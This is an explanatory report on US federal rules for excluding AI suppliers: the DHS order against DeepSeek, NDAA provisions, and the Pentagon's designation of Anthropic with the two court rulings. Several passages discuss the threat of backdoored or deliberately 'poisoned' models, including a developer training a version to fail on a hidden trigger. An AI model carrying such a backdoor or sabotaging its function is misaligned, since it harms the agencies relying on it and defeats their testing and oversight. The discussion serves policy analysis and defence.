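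The contractor can ask for a waiver when the new order is added. The contracting officer decides whether to pursue it, and the official who issued the order decides whether to grant it. The contractor must also include the clause in its subcontracts, including those for commercial products, although subcontractors don't have to do the quarterly search.

Lawyers disagree about how clear the word "use" is. LexBlog interprets it as use in performing the particular contract, which is narrower than the comparable ban on Huawei and other Chinese telecommunications equipment. On that reading, a contractor could keep an excluded model for unrelated commercial customers. But National Law Review's *Order Up* (2025) points out that neither the act nor the regulations define use in performance of a contract. The wording leaves it unclear, for example, whether a contractor must file a report when an engineer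 working on a federal project asks an excluded chatbot to explain an error message.

### Where the clause has moved

The clause is moving as part of a rewrite of the whole FAR, which President Trump ordered in April 2025. The published regulation still contained 52.204-30 in March 2026, but by then many agencies had adopted replacement text through class deviations, which are temporary departures from the FAR. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 40*, told GSA's contracting staff to stop using 52.204-30 in new contracts from 3 November 2025. They now use clause 52.240-91, which combines the supply-chain orders with the bans on Kaspersky, TikTok and certain drones and telecommunications equipment. DHS adopted the same replacement. Tenaglia (2026) approved a supplement to the rewritten part 40 that adds defence rules for the Pentagon.

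The government proposed permanent text on 23 June 2026 and took comments until 23 July. *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the proposal would move the contract prohibitions to clause 52.240-3 and keep the quarterly search. A single deadline of 72 hours after discovery would replace the current reporting periods. The reasonable inquiry would still not require an audit. A contractor has to check which version its contract contains, but the central duty not to supply or use excluded products is the same in both.

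A separate proposal would let an individual agency exclude a supplier from its own contracts, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026). The proposal would add to the FAR a power that Congress created in the same 2018 act. Contractors would have to watch for single-agency exclusions as well as orders that began with the Federal Acquisition Security Council.

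### The order against Acronis

The first public order excluded Acronis AG, a Swiss company that sells backup and cybersecurity software. The Director of National Intelligence's office issued it as both an exclusion and a removal order. It covers every product and service from Acronis, its parent and its affiliates, and has no end date (Morgan Lewis, *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order*, 2025).

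Law firms disagree about when ODNI issued the order. Inside Government Contracts gives 15 September 2025, but National Law Review says that the SAM.gov record was created that day and the order was published on 18 September. The order took effect on 11 July, but contractors could not find it until 18 September. If Acronis received its notice on 11 July, its 60 days to go to court ended on 9 September, before the public knew that the order existed.

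The order applies only to intelligence agencies and systems that handle sensitive compartmented information, but it also made Acronis products harder to buy for agencies it did not bind. GSA removed the products from its online store, GSA Advantage, and announced that it would change its shared contracts to exclude them. Civilian agencies also buy through those contracts. The rewritten FAR now directs agencies that run shared contracts to apply all three officials' orders.

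ODNI published no reasons for the order. The act requires the issuing official to explain an order only to the named company, as far as security allows, and to notify Congress. Secrecy may protect intelligence sources, but it makes the order less useful to everyone else. A civilian agency that uses Acronis software cannot tell whether the problem is a flaw in the code, where customers' data goes, or who controls the company. Outsiders also cannot check whether ODNI followed the ban on orders based solely on foreign ownership.

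### How well the law fits free weights

Much of this procedure is designed for purchases. An exclusion order applies to "procurement actions", so it would stop an agency from paying an excluded developer for API access or buying a product from it. The order probably would not stop an employee from downloading the developer's free weights from a hub, because that is not procurement in the usual sense.

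A removal order suits free model weights better because it applies to whatever is on a federal system, however it got there. Its weakness is that the act covers removing articles but does not expressly forbid installing them later. The sensible reading is that an agency may not reinstall what it was ordered to remove. An official can avoid the dispute by explicitly forbidding new downloads, or an agency can block them under its ordinary authority over its own machines.

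AI models are also harder to identify than hardware. A contractor reporting an excluded router can give its brand and model number, but anyone can rename a copy of an AI model, compress it or train it further. Each change to the weights produces a different file, so an order that listed particular files would quickly go out of date. Naming the developer avoids this problem, but leaves it unclear how much someone else must change a model before it stops being the developer's product.

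A search of purchasing records would miss most of these models. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, used Chinese models without paying the developers or signing contracts with them. The reasonable inquiry covers any information in the contractor's possession, which should include code and download logs as well as invoices. But the contractor does not have to commission an audit, so it could easily miss a model that a subcontractor renamed years ago.

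The procedure also gives commercial suppliers reasons to cooperate that developers of free models lack. A company with federal customers can keep its sales by answering the council's notice and fixing the problem. A developer that gives its weights away loses no federal revenue when agencies remove them, and the council may have no address for an anonymous uploader. An American laboratory that depends on the model has more to lose, but the council sends its notice to the named source instead. A federal agency, by contrast, can request an exception.

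The act still has some use against AI models. The definition of supply-chain risk covers data collection and deliberate tampering, and the council can recommend an order against a particular article instead of a whole company. It could exclude a developer's app and API while allowing agencies to run the weights on disconnected machines. The council's duty to consider less intrusive measures should lead it to examine this option, since disconnection removes the data risk with little burden on agencies.

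### Bills to change the council's role

The *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), which Representative John Moolenaar introduced in the House, would make origin a more direct ground for exclusion by requiring the council to list AI that a "foreign adversary" produced or developed. After enactment, the council would have 60 days to compile the list, and OMB would have 180 days to publish it. Agencies could not acquire or use the listed AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *No Adversarial AI Act (HR 4142) was introduced to House of Representatives* (2025). They could make exceptions for purposes such as scientific research and counterterrorism, but would have to give written notice.

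The word "use" would cover models that an agency downloads for free instead of buying. The list would be based on who made a model, not what risk it poses. According to Congress Docket's *To protect the United States Government from foreign adversary AI*, an owner could get its AI off the list by certifying that no foreign adversary produced or developed it, if the council agreed. Evidence that the model was safe would not qualify it for removal. The council would have to update the list at least every 180 days, which is slow when developers release new models every few weeks.

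Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters introduced a companion bill, which was still in committee in April 2026, according to LegisTrack's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025). Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi also offered the list as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*, the House's defence bill for fiscal 2026.

As introduced on 30 January 2026, the *Federal Acquisition Security Council Improvement Act of 2026* would move the council into the Executive Office of the President, give it a permanent staff office and require more senior members. It would also create a category called "source of concern", which includes any source subject to a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, and so practically every company based in China. The council would evaluate these companies, but it still could not recommend an order based on foreign ownership alone.

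Congress could go further by designating a company in a statute as a "covered source of concern". The ban on orders based only on ownership would then no longer protect the company. Within 270 days, the council would have to send the three officials an order against the company or explain to Congress why it had not. The officials could no longer decline to issue the order and would have 90 days to do so. They could, however, waive its application for up to a year and renew the waiver for 180 days. The order could take effect as late as a year after it was issued, so even without a waiver, almost two years could pass between Congress naming a company and agencies having to act.

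The council could also exclude suppliers that use a designated company in performing federal contracts. If Congress designated DeepSeek, an American help-desk vendor whose product relied on DeepSeek's API could face exclusion. It is less clear whether the same would apply to a vendor that had only downloaded the weights, because DeepSeek would have no part in running the product.

The House Oversight Committee approved an amended version by 40 votes to 1 on 4 February 2026, according to the bill tracker Legilist (2026). In mid-June, wtfvote.us (2026) still listed that vote as the latest action. Like the No Adversarial AI Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

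## What does the 2026 order against DeepSeek require, and on what evidence?

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin used the council's procedure against DeepSeek in Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, dated 24 July 2026. The order requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they have. The department (DHS) made the order public almost three months later, filing it for public inspection on 19 October and publishing it in the Federal Register on 20 October as an appendix to document 2026-21447, according to The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026).

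DHS published a summary of the risks it sees in DeepSeek, whereas the Director of National Intelligence gave no public reasons for excluding Acronis. Most of the risks in the summary come from sending data to DeepSeek's servers. The order also covers copies of the models that never contact those servers, even though most of the risks don't apply to them.

### Whom the order binds

The order applies to civilian agencies in the executive branch, including the Treasury, State and Justice Departments. It does not cover their national security systems or systems that handle sensitive compartmented information. The Defense Department is not a civilian agency, so the order does not affect its staff who used DeepSeek through Ask Sage.

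The Energy Department is a civilian agency, so the order probably covers the unclassified systems of its national laboratories, including those that contractors run. Since July 2026, a laboratory that wants to keep a DeepSeek model for research has probably needed exceptions from both DHS and the Energy Department.

The order binds companies only through their federal contracts, under the standard clause that the law firm PilieroMazza explains in *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the ban applies to prime contractors and subcontractors serving federal agencies. Companies with no federal work have no duty under the order, which is consistent with the report in *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026) that private businesses and individuals may still use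 DeepSeek.

### What agencies must stop buying and what they must remove

Agencies had to exclude DeepSeek, its affiliated entities and their products from procurement as soon as Mullin issued the order. Bot Mutiny, which quotes the order at length, reports that the exclusion also applies to lists of approved products, lists of service providers' equipment, and e-commerce markets. Federal employees often order software from such lists without running a new competition, so a product left on one could still reach an agency after the ban.

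The removal requirement is broader. Agencies must remove DeepSeek's products, its affiliates' products, and third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations", or else seek an exception. DHS gave them no time to phase the products out. Bot Mutiny describes only the removal requirement as mentioning third-party products. Read literally, the two requirements would let an agency buy an American vendor's tool that contains a DeepSeek model, then require the agency to remove it at once. DHS presumably did not intend that, and a sensible contracting officer would treat the tool as excluded from the start.

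It is unclear how much a vendor must have used a DeepSeek model before its product counts as "developed using" one, but in plainer cases the order covers all five forms of use. The app and the API are DeepSeek's own services. A copy of R1 on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud is either a DeepSeek product or a third-party service built on one, and the same reasoning applies to weights on an agency's own machine. Among the bans of early 2025, only the Navy's email was clearly as broad.

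The DHS order also names DeepSeek's affiliates. This avoids a weakness in the No DeepSeek on Government Devices bill, whose coverage depends on what High-Flyer owns. Liang Wenfeng controls both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, so High-Flyer probably counts as an affiliate even if it holds no shares in DeepSeek. Because the order names a developer instead of particular models, it covers later releases automatically. DeepSeek released an updated model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, in October 2026, a few days before DHS published the order, and civilian agencies were already under orders not to buy it.

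### The 60-day route to an exception

An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must ask in writing within 60 days after the order is issued. The request must meet the act's usual test of a "compelling justification", which here can include the national interest. CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, reviews the request and approves or rejects it in writing.

If counted from 24 July, the order's 60-day window ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice does not explain how to count the window against the July date. If the count began with publication, agencies would have until 19 December. The September deadline is the more natural reading, because DHS tied both the window and the purchasing ban to "issuance" and gave July as the original release date.

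The delay in publication may not have hurt agencies much, since DHS presumably sent them the order in July. Their suppliers and outside research partners were worse off, because a vendor that did not know a product was banned could not urge a federal customer to request an exception for it. The order was published 88 days after its date, compared with 69 days in the Acronis case.

The deadline also works poorly for embedded models. Suppose an agency learned in November that its help-desk software ran on a compressed copy of R1. If the deadline is counted from July, it would have passed weeks before the agency knew it needed to make a request. The agency would then have to remove the software immediately or persuade CISA to accept a late request. If replacing an embedded model takes as long as DoorDash estimated, immediate removal could leave the agency without the software for months.

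Security research faces a similar problem. The No DeepSeek bill would have required exceptions for security researchers, but Bot Mutiny lists no such exemption in the order. A civilian agency that wanted to test DeepSeek's weights for a backdoor on its own systems would therefore need CISA's approval to keep them. The agency should be able to justify that request easily, particularly if it used a disconnected machine.

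Until an agency has removed everything, DHS encourages but does not require it to monitor traffic in and out of its network, log more activity, add controls against data theft and flag anomalies. These steps could reveal a forgotten tool that still calls DeepSeek's API or malicious code that tries to contact an outside server, but they would not reveal a model that writes insecure code, because that output looks like any other text on the network.

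### The reasons DHS gives

DHS makes eight main statements in its summary of risks. The table below sorts them by subject and by whether they would still apply to weights on a machine with no outside connection.

| What DHS states | What it concerns | Does it apply to a disconnected copy? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek is a foreign, privately owned company in China | The company | Only as a reason to ask what the company did before release |
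| DeepSeek's servers are in China | Hosted service | No |
| Chinese law gives the government's cyber and intelligence bodies extensive access to private companies' infrastructure | Mainly the hosted service | Not for prompts, but possibly for tampering before release |
| Creating an account on a DeepSeek-hosted model gives the company personal information and may let it track and fingerprint users | Hosted service | No |
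| Prompts typed into DeepSeek's applications may carry sensitive data to China | Hosted service and app | No |
| That data could yield useful intelligence on Americans or government programs | Hosted service and app | No |
| The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities | Weights and the files packaged with them | Yes |
| Security research found multiple critical vulnerabilities in the iOS app | App | No |

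The statements about data are the best supported, since they match DeepSeek's privacy policy and Chinese law. DHS is also more careful here than the House select committee was in its press release. It writes that prompts "may" carry sensitive data to China and that the data "could" be useful to an intelligence service, but it doesn't claim that DeepSeek has handed over anyone's prompts.

DHS recognises in one place that other companies can run DeepSeek's models, where its sentence about accounts covers only "DeepSeek-hosted instances", as Woollacott quotes it. In the next sentence, which is less precise, DHS argues that DeepSeek's most popular applications may send data to China because they work by prompt and response, which requires "presenting information to the model". But every chatbot works this way, including one running on a laptop that sends nothing to China.

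The order's main weakness is that it covers more than its reasons justify, and The Dispute Index also notes that the order is broader than its discussion of hosted models. As with the select committee's proposed ban, the data risk does not justify removing weights from a disconnected machine, so the argument for removing them depends almost entirely on the statement about malware.

### What supports the statement about malware

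"Malware or other security vulnerabilities" could mean hostile code packaged with the weights, an ordinary bug in the software that loads them, poor training that leads the model to write insecure code, or a deliberate backdoor. DHS does not specify which it means, and each requires different evidence and remedies.

DHS follows the statement with the research on the iOS app. Woollacott links the two more closely, following the concern about the models with the claim that research has "indeed" found critical vulnerabilities in the app. But the app and the weights are separate, and someone who downloads the weights from a hub never installs the code that NowSecure tested. NowSecure's findings are fair evidence that DeepSeek was careless about security, which is a reason to examine its other work, but not evidence of a fault in the models.

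The order's other known sources do not support DHS's statement either. Bot Mutiny lists DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee report and the NowSecure analysis among the works in the order's footnotes. To support the statement, DHS would need research based on inspecting the model files or testing the models' behavior, and none of these three sources reports finding malware or a backdoor by either method.

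DHS may have stronger unpublished evidence. Mullin issued the order after reviewing the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", and the government can withhold classified parts of that record even from DeepSeek. The public summary, as reported, gives no reason for rejecting the obvious less intrusive measure of allowing disconnected copies.

The order probably does not need proof of malware to survive in court, because the risk to data is enough to justify action against DeepSeek's services. DHS also cites the servers, the law and the app, so the order does not rest on foreign ownership alone. A challenger would have a better chance arguing that the order is too broad because the record supports removing the hosted service but not the weights.

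In September 2026, after Mullin had issued the order, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI also accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called this malicious distillation and thought the Chinese government likely knew about it. DHS does not cite the accusation in the order. If true, it is a serious complaint about how DeepSeek built its models, but copying an American model's answers would not in itself make the copy dangerous to a federal user.

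### How China and DeepSeek responded

On 20 October, when asked about the order, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing tech and trade issues" and promised to protect Chinese businesses' rights (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 20, 2026*, 2026).

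China's commerce ministry went further the same day. It accused the United States of disregarding a consensus between the two countries' leaders and of discriminating against Chinese AI companies, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, an article by Zhang (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry threatened "all necessary measures", without specifying them, against any action that substantively harmed China's interests. In these statements, neither ministry disputed that DeepSeek stores users' data in China or that Chinese authorities can demand it.

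The Chinese analysts Zhang interviewed argued that the order would hurt American agencies most. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, predicted that it would substantially raise what agencies and contractors pay for AI. Ma gave no figures, and the prediction is hard to assess without knowing how much the agencies used DeepSeek. If they had already kept it off their systems, they would have little to replace.

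Ma is more convincing about the order's limits and its effect on contractors. Anyone can download the weights and run them, so the government can restrict federal agencies' use of them but cannot stop their wider spread. Ma also sees the order as part of an effort to make Chinese models costlier and politically riskier for American companies. DHS does not state that aim, but the order could easily have that effect. A software company with both federal and private customers may find it simpler to drop DeepSeek altogether than to maintain two versions of a product.

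DeepSeek seems not to have responded publicly. Bot Mutiny found no statement from the company in the notice or in TechCrunch's report of 20 October, and the first week's coverage mentions no court challenge. If the council followed its procedure, DeepSeek had a chance to object before July, in a process that officials keep confidential. The company has 60 days to go to court from when it learned of the order. If DHS notified it on 24 July, that period ended on 22 September. If it first learned from the public filing on 19 October, it has until 18 December 2026.

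### Federal use and compliance since October

The order's publication did not reveal how much DeepSeek software civilian agencies were using. Evidence from 2025, such as the Agriculture Department's single recorded attempt to reach the chatbot, suggests employees rarely used it. Removing the app and website probably took little work for the departments that had already blocked the site.

Products from other vendors are likely to be the harder part. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls them a major tracking challenge. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models have accounted for more than 30 per cent of the tokens that US companies use every week since 8 February 2026, and for as much as 46 per cent, according to CNBC figures that Zhang cites. OpenRouter's customers are not typical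 of American business, let alone of federal suppliers, and the figures include models from companies other than DeepSeek. Still, some of the developers who build products on these models may also sell to the government.

The October reports do not include the number of products agencies have removed, exceptions they have requested or exceptions CISA has granted. A low number of removals would be hard to interpret, because agencies might have had little DeepSeek software or might not have found it. The Secretary must review the order by July 2027 and could use that review to ask agencies what they found and to reconsider whether the order should cover disconnected copies.

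## What rules bind defence and intelligence systems?

Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek does not bind the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. Congress had already set rules for both in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law, enacted in December 2025. The act bans DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems but leaves decisions about other Chinese models to the Secretary of Defense.

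The Secretary can also use two older statutes to exclude a supplier without a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council. In March 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth used both against Anthropic, an American AI company. Anthropic sued, and judges have since had to decide what "supply-chain risk" means for an AI model.

### What section 1532 bans

Section 1532 required the Secretary to order the exclusion and removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices within 30 days, by mid-January 2026. The term means any AI, or successor AI, developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer. It also covers AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20 per cent stake, according to the text in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

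The section's wording avoids two weaknesses of the No DeepSeek on Government Devices bill. It names DeepSeek itself, so nobody has to prove that High-Flyer owns it, and it covers whatever DeepSeek developed, rather than an "application". It therefore covers R1 weights on a Pentagon workstation, even if the machine has no network connection, and a copy of R1 that staff reach through a platform such as Ask Sage. The section doesn't define "successor", so it is less clear how it applies to models that other people derive from R1.

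For other foreign developers, the Secretary has only to consider acting. Within the same 30 days he "shall consider issuing" guidance to exclude AI developed by a "covered artificial intelligence company" if he determines that it poses a risk to national security. A company that makes or provides AI models or applications falls into this category if it meets any one of these tests:

- It is domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
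- It is on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List, which combines various export-control and sanctions lists, or on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.
- One of the four countries owns, controls or influences it, and nothing has been done to contain that influence.

Alibaba is domiciled in China and so meets the first test, which means the Secretary could exclude its Qwen models. But section 1532 does not itself ban them. A Secretary who considered guidance in January 2026 and decided against issuing it would have complied with the law. A program manager therefore has to look for guidance from the Secretary to find out whether a Qwen model may run on a Pentagon system.

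The text is also unclear about whether the Secretary must assess the company or its AI, because the phrase "which the Secretary determines poses a risk" could refer to either. If it refers to the AI, he would have to consider how a particular model behaves or how the department uses it. If it refers to the company, he could exclude all its models without examining any of them.

Several summaries describe the section as a much wider ban. *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), from the law firm WilmerHale, says that it bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI systems from all four countries and bars contractors from using them. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress on its laws, describes it in much the same way in *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. A roundup from ETO, the research group that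 runs AGORA, also says that the Pentagon must remove AI from companies that are on the lists or under foreign influence.

These summaries merge the mandatory rule with the optional one. The law firm Freshfields is closer to the text when it says the provisions primarily target one corporate family. If DoorDash's estimate of six months to replace one embedded model is typical, a contractor that relied on one of these summaries could spend that long removing a Qwen model that section 1532 allowed it to keep.

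### The contractor rule and the waivers

Since mid-January 2026, section 1532 has also forbidden contractors to use covered AI "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the Pentagon. This rule applies without guidance from the Secretary. Contractors must avoid models from other covered companies only if the Secretary issues guidance against them.

Like the clause that carries FASCSA orders, section 1532 depends on what the contractor uses the AI for. An engineer who asks a DeepSeek model to fix code for a Pentagon project violates the rule, even if the model is a free download on a personal laptop, but may use the same model for a commercial customer. Unlike the FASCSA clause, section 1532 has no reporting deadlines or standard of reasonable inquiry, and it doesn't mention subcontractors. Read literally, it would put a contractor in breach for using a tool that contained DeepSeek's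 R1, even if the contractor didn't know the model was there.

The Secretary can waive any of these prohibitions, case by case, on one of four grounds:

- scientifically valid research
- evaluation, training, testing or other analysis needed for national security
- counterterrorism, counterintelligence or other military operations that support national security
- mission-critical functions

He must find that the waiver is necessary and take whatever steps he thinks necessary to reduce the risk. The section sets no deadline for requests and doesn't require him to tell Congress about a waiver. Waivers for testing give Pentagon researchers a clear way to keep DeepSeek's weights and examine them for backdoors, whereas civilian researchers have to fit such work into the general exception in Homeland Security's order. The ground for mission-critical functions is the broadest and could cover a logistics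 system whose embedded model would take months to replace.

### Intelligence systems and section 6604

Section 6604 of the same act, which covers the intelligence agencies, is narrower. It gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards that require the removal of "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from the agencies' national security systems. The standards must also cover systems that contractors run for the agencies. They must allow exceptions for national security and research, with rules for reducing the risk in each case, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*.

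Congress used the language of the No DeepSeek bill here, which leaves the same gap for weights on a disconnected machine. The gap matters less for the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, because section 1532 covers its systems too. The Central Intelligence Agency is outside the department, so neither section would clearly forbid one of its analysts from running R1 on a classified machine with no outside connection. The Director of National Intelligence could close the gap by writing broader standards or issuing a FASCSA order, and the agency can ban the model on its own authority.

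Section 1513 covers AI in general and calls for a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards that the Pentagon can apply when it buys AI. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* lists the risks the framework has to address, including supply-chain and workforce risks, tampering by adversaries and data theft. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, counts these procurement requirements among the act's most important AI provisions. They could help protect against tampered American models, which section 1532 does not cover.

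### Two older powers to exclude a supplier

Congress passed what is now 10 U.S.C. 3252 in 2010, out of concern that a globalised technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. The second power, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the 2018 act that created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, but an agency head can use it acting alone. The government now proposes to write this single-agency power into the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

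| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Defense | The head of any executive agency, for that agency |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
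| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Normally 30 days to respond, but the agency can act first in urgent cases |
| How far it reaches | National security systems and the technology bought for them | The agency's information technology more generally, including what contractors supply |

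Section 3252 relies mainly on checks inside the government. The Secretary must consult procurement officials and explain to congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they were not reasonably available. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Northern District of California's ruling in one of Anthropic's two cases, suggests that Congress omitted the usual hearing because it expected most targets to be foreign adversaries without due-process rights.

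The same court noted that section 3252 does not let the Secretary exclude a company from other agencies' work. The Secretary also cannot use it to make all defence contractors stop dealing with that company. When Anthropic contested a section 4713 exclusion, Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that suppliers bring such challenges in the D.C. Circuit, under the same 60-day limit as for a FASCSA order.

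### How the Pentagon came to exclude Anthropic

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not identified any supply-chain risk in the company before March 2026.

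The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over contract terms. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing surveillance law was written without AI's capabilities in mind. The restrictions were only contractual, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on Pentagon systems.

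On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to military systems and the second that it is essential to the military.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic received two formal letters on 4 March, one under each statute, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The Pentagon's chief information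 officer then ordered the department's components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### What the Pentagon feared

The government's reasons come mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also cited Anthropic's statements to the press and an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned how the military was using Claude.

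The claim about interference during an operation did not hold up in court. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a deployed model, and the government did not rebut it. A deployed Claude model is a fixed set of weights, so Anthropic can change it only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they use it. The government then told the court that its true concern was a future version that Anthropic had deliberately "poisoned", rather than live access. It used the word for any deliberate corruption of the model, which is broader than NIST's definition.

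A developer could train a new version of its model to fail at certain tasks, and testers who did not know the trigger might miss the change. But any AI developer could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's case therefore depended on whether it could trust Anthropic in particular.

Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argues that a supplier of critical military AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of its product. An officer planning an operation does need to know that the software will work. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help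 with the change.

The government's better argument for going further than ending Anthropic's own agreement is about subcontractors. Claude reached the Pentagon through other companies' platforms, so ending that agreement alone would not have kept it out of their products. The trial judge was not persuaded. Michael's memo had not raised the problem, and ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with companies that the government has suspended or debarred.

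The government also kept dealing with the company it had called hostile. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here". In April, according to news reports that the court cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model. These dealings are hard to reconcile with a risk so serious that only exclusion could address it, though some people in the Pentagon may still have feared sabotage.

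### The two courts' rulings

Judge Rita Lin in California provisionally blocked the section 3252 designation in March, and the government appealed. On 27 August 2026 she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and breached the statute.

She read section 3252 as covering "covert acts or hacks", not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She found no articulable reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The procedure was also defective, because Hegseth had asserted that less intrusive measures were unavailable but had not discussed any, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

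Lin rejected the argument that Trump's instruction violated the separation of powers, but found that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction. Under the injunction, the Pentagon can still lawfully end its contracts. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal again.

Her ruling did not affect the designation under section 4713, which only the D.C. Circuit could review. In April that court had refused to suspend the designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The Pentagon reconsidered the designation in June and kept it, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

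On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority found that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing functions that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude and bar its use in defence work. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk.

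Contractors have to follow both cases. The law firm A&O Shearman warned them in the spring that the California injunction did not lift their obligations under section 4713, and the September ruling left those obligations in place. A company that works for both the Pentagon and the Agriculture Department may be barred from using Claude in its defence contracts but free to use it in the others.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels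 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

### Foreign control, sabotage or something wider

Neither statute's definition of supply-chain risk mentions a supplier's nationality. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for the older power described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", but the last phrase could include Americans. Lin interprets the essential element as a covert hostile act. A foreign developer's ties to its government might make such an act more likely, but an American company with a record of tampering would also qualify as a supply-chain risk.

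The D.C. Circuit's interpretation is broader, since it covers a supplier that might redesign its product to enforce limits it had announced publicly. The difference comes partly from the statutes' wording. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", and "manipulate" implies hostility less strongly than "subvert", so both courts could be right about the statutes they were interpreting.

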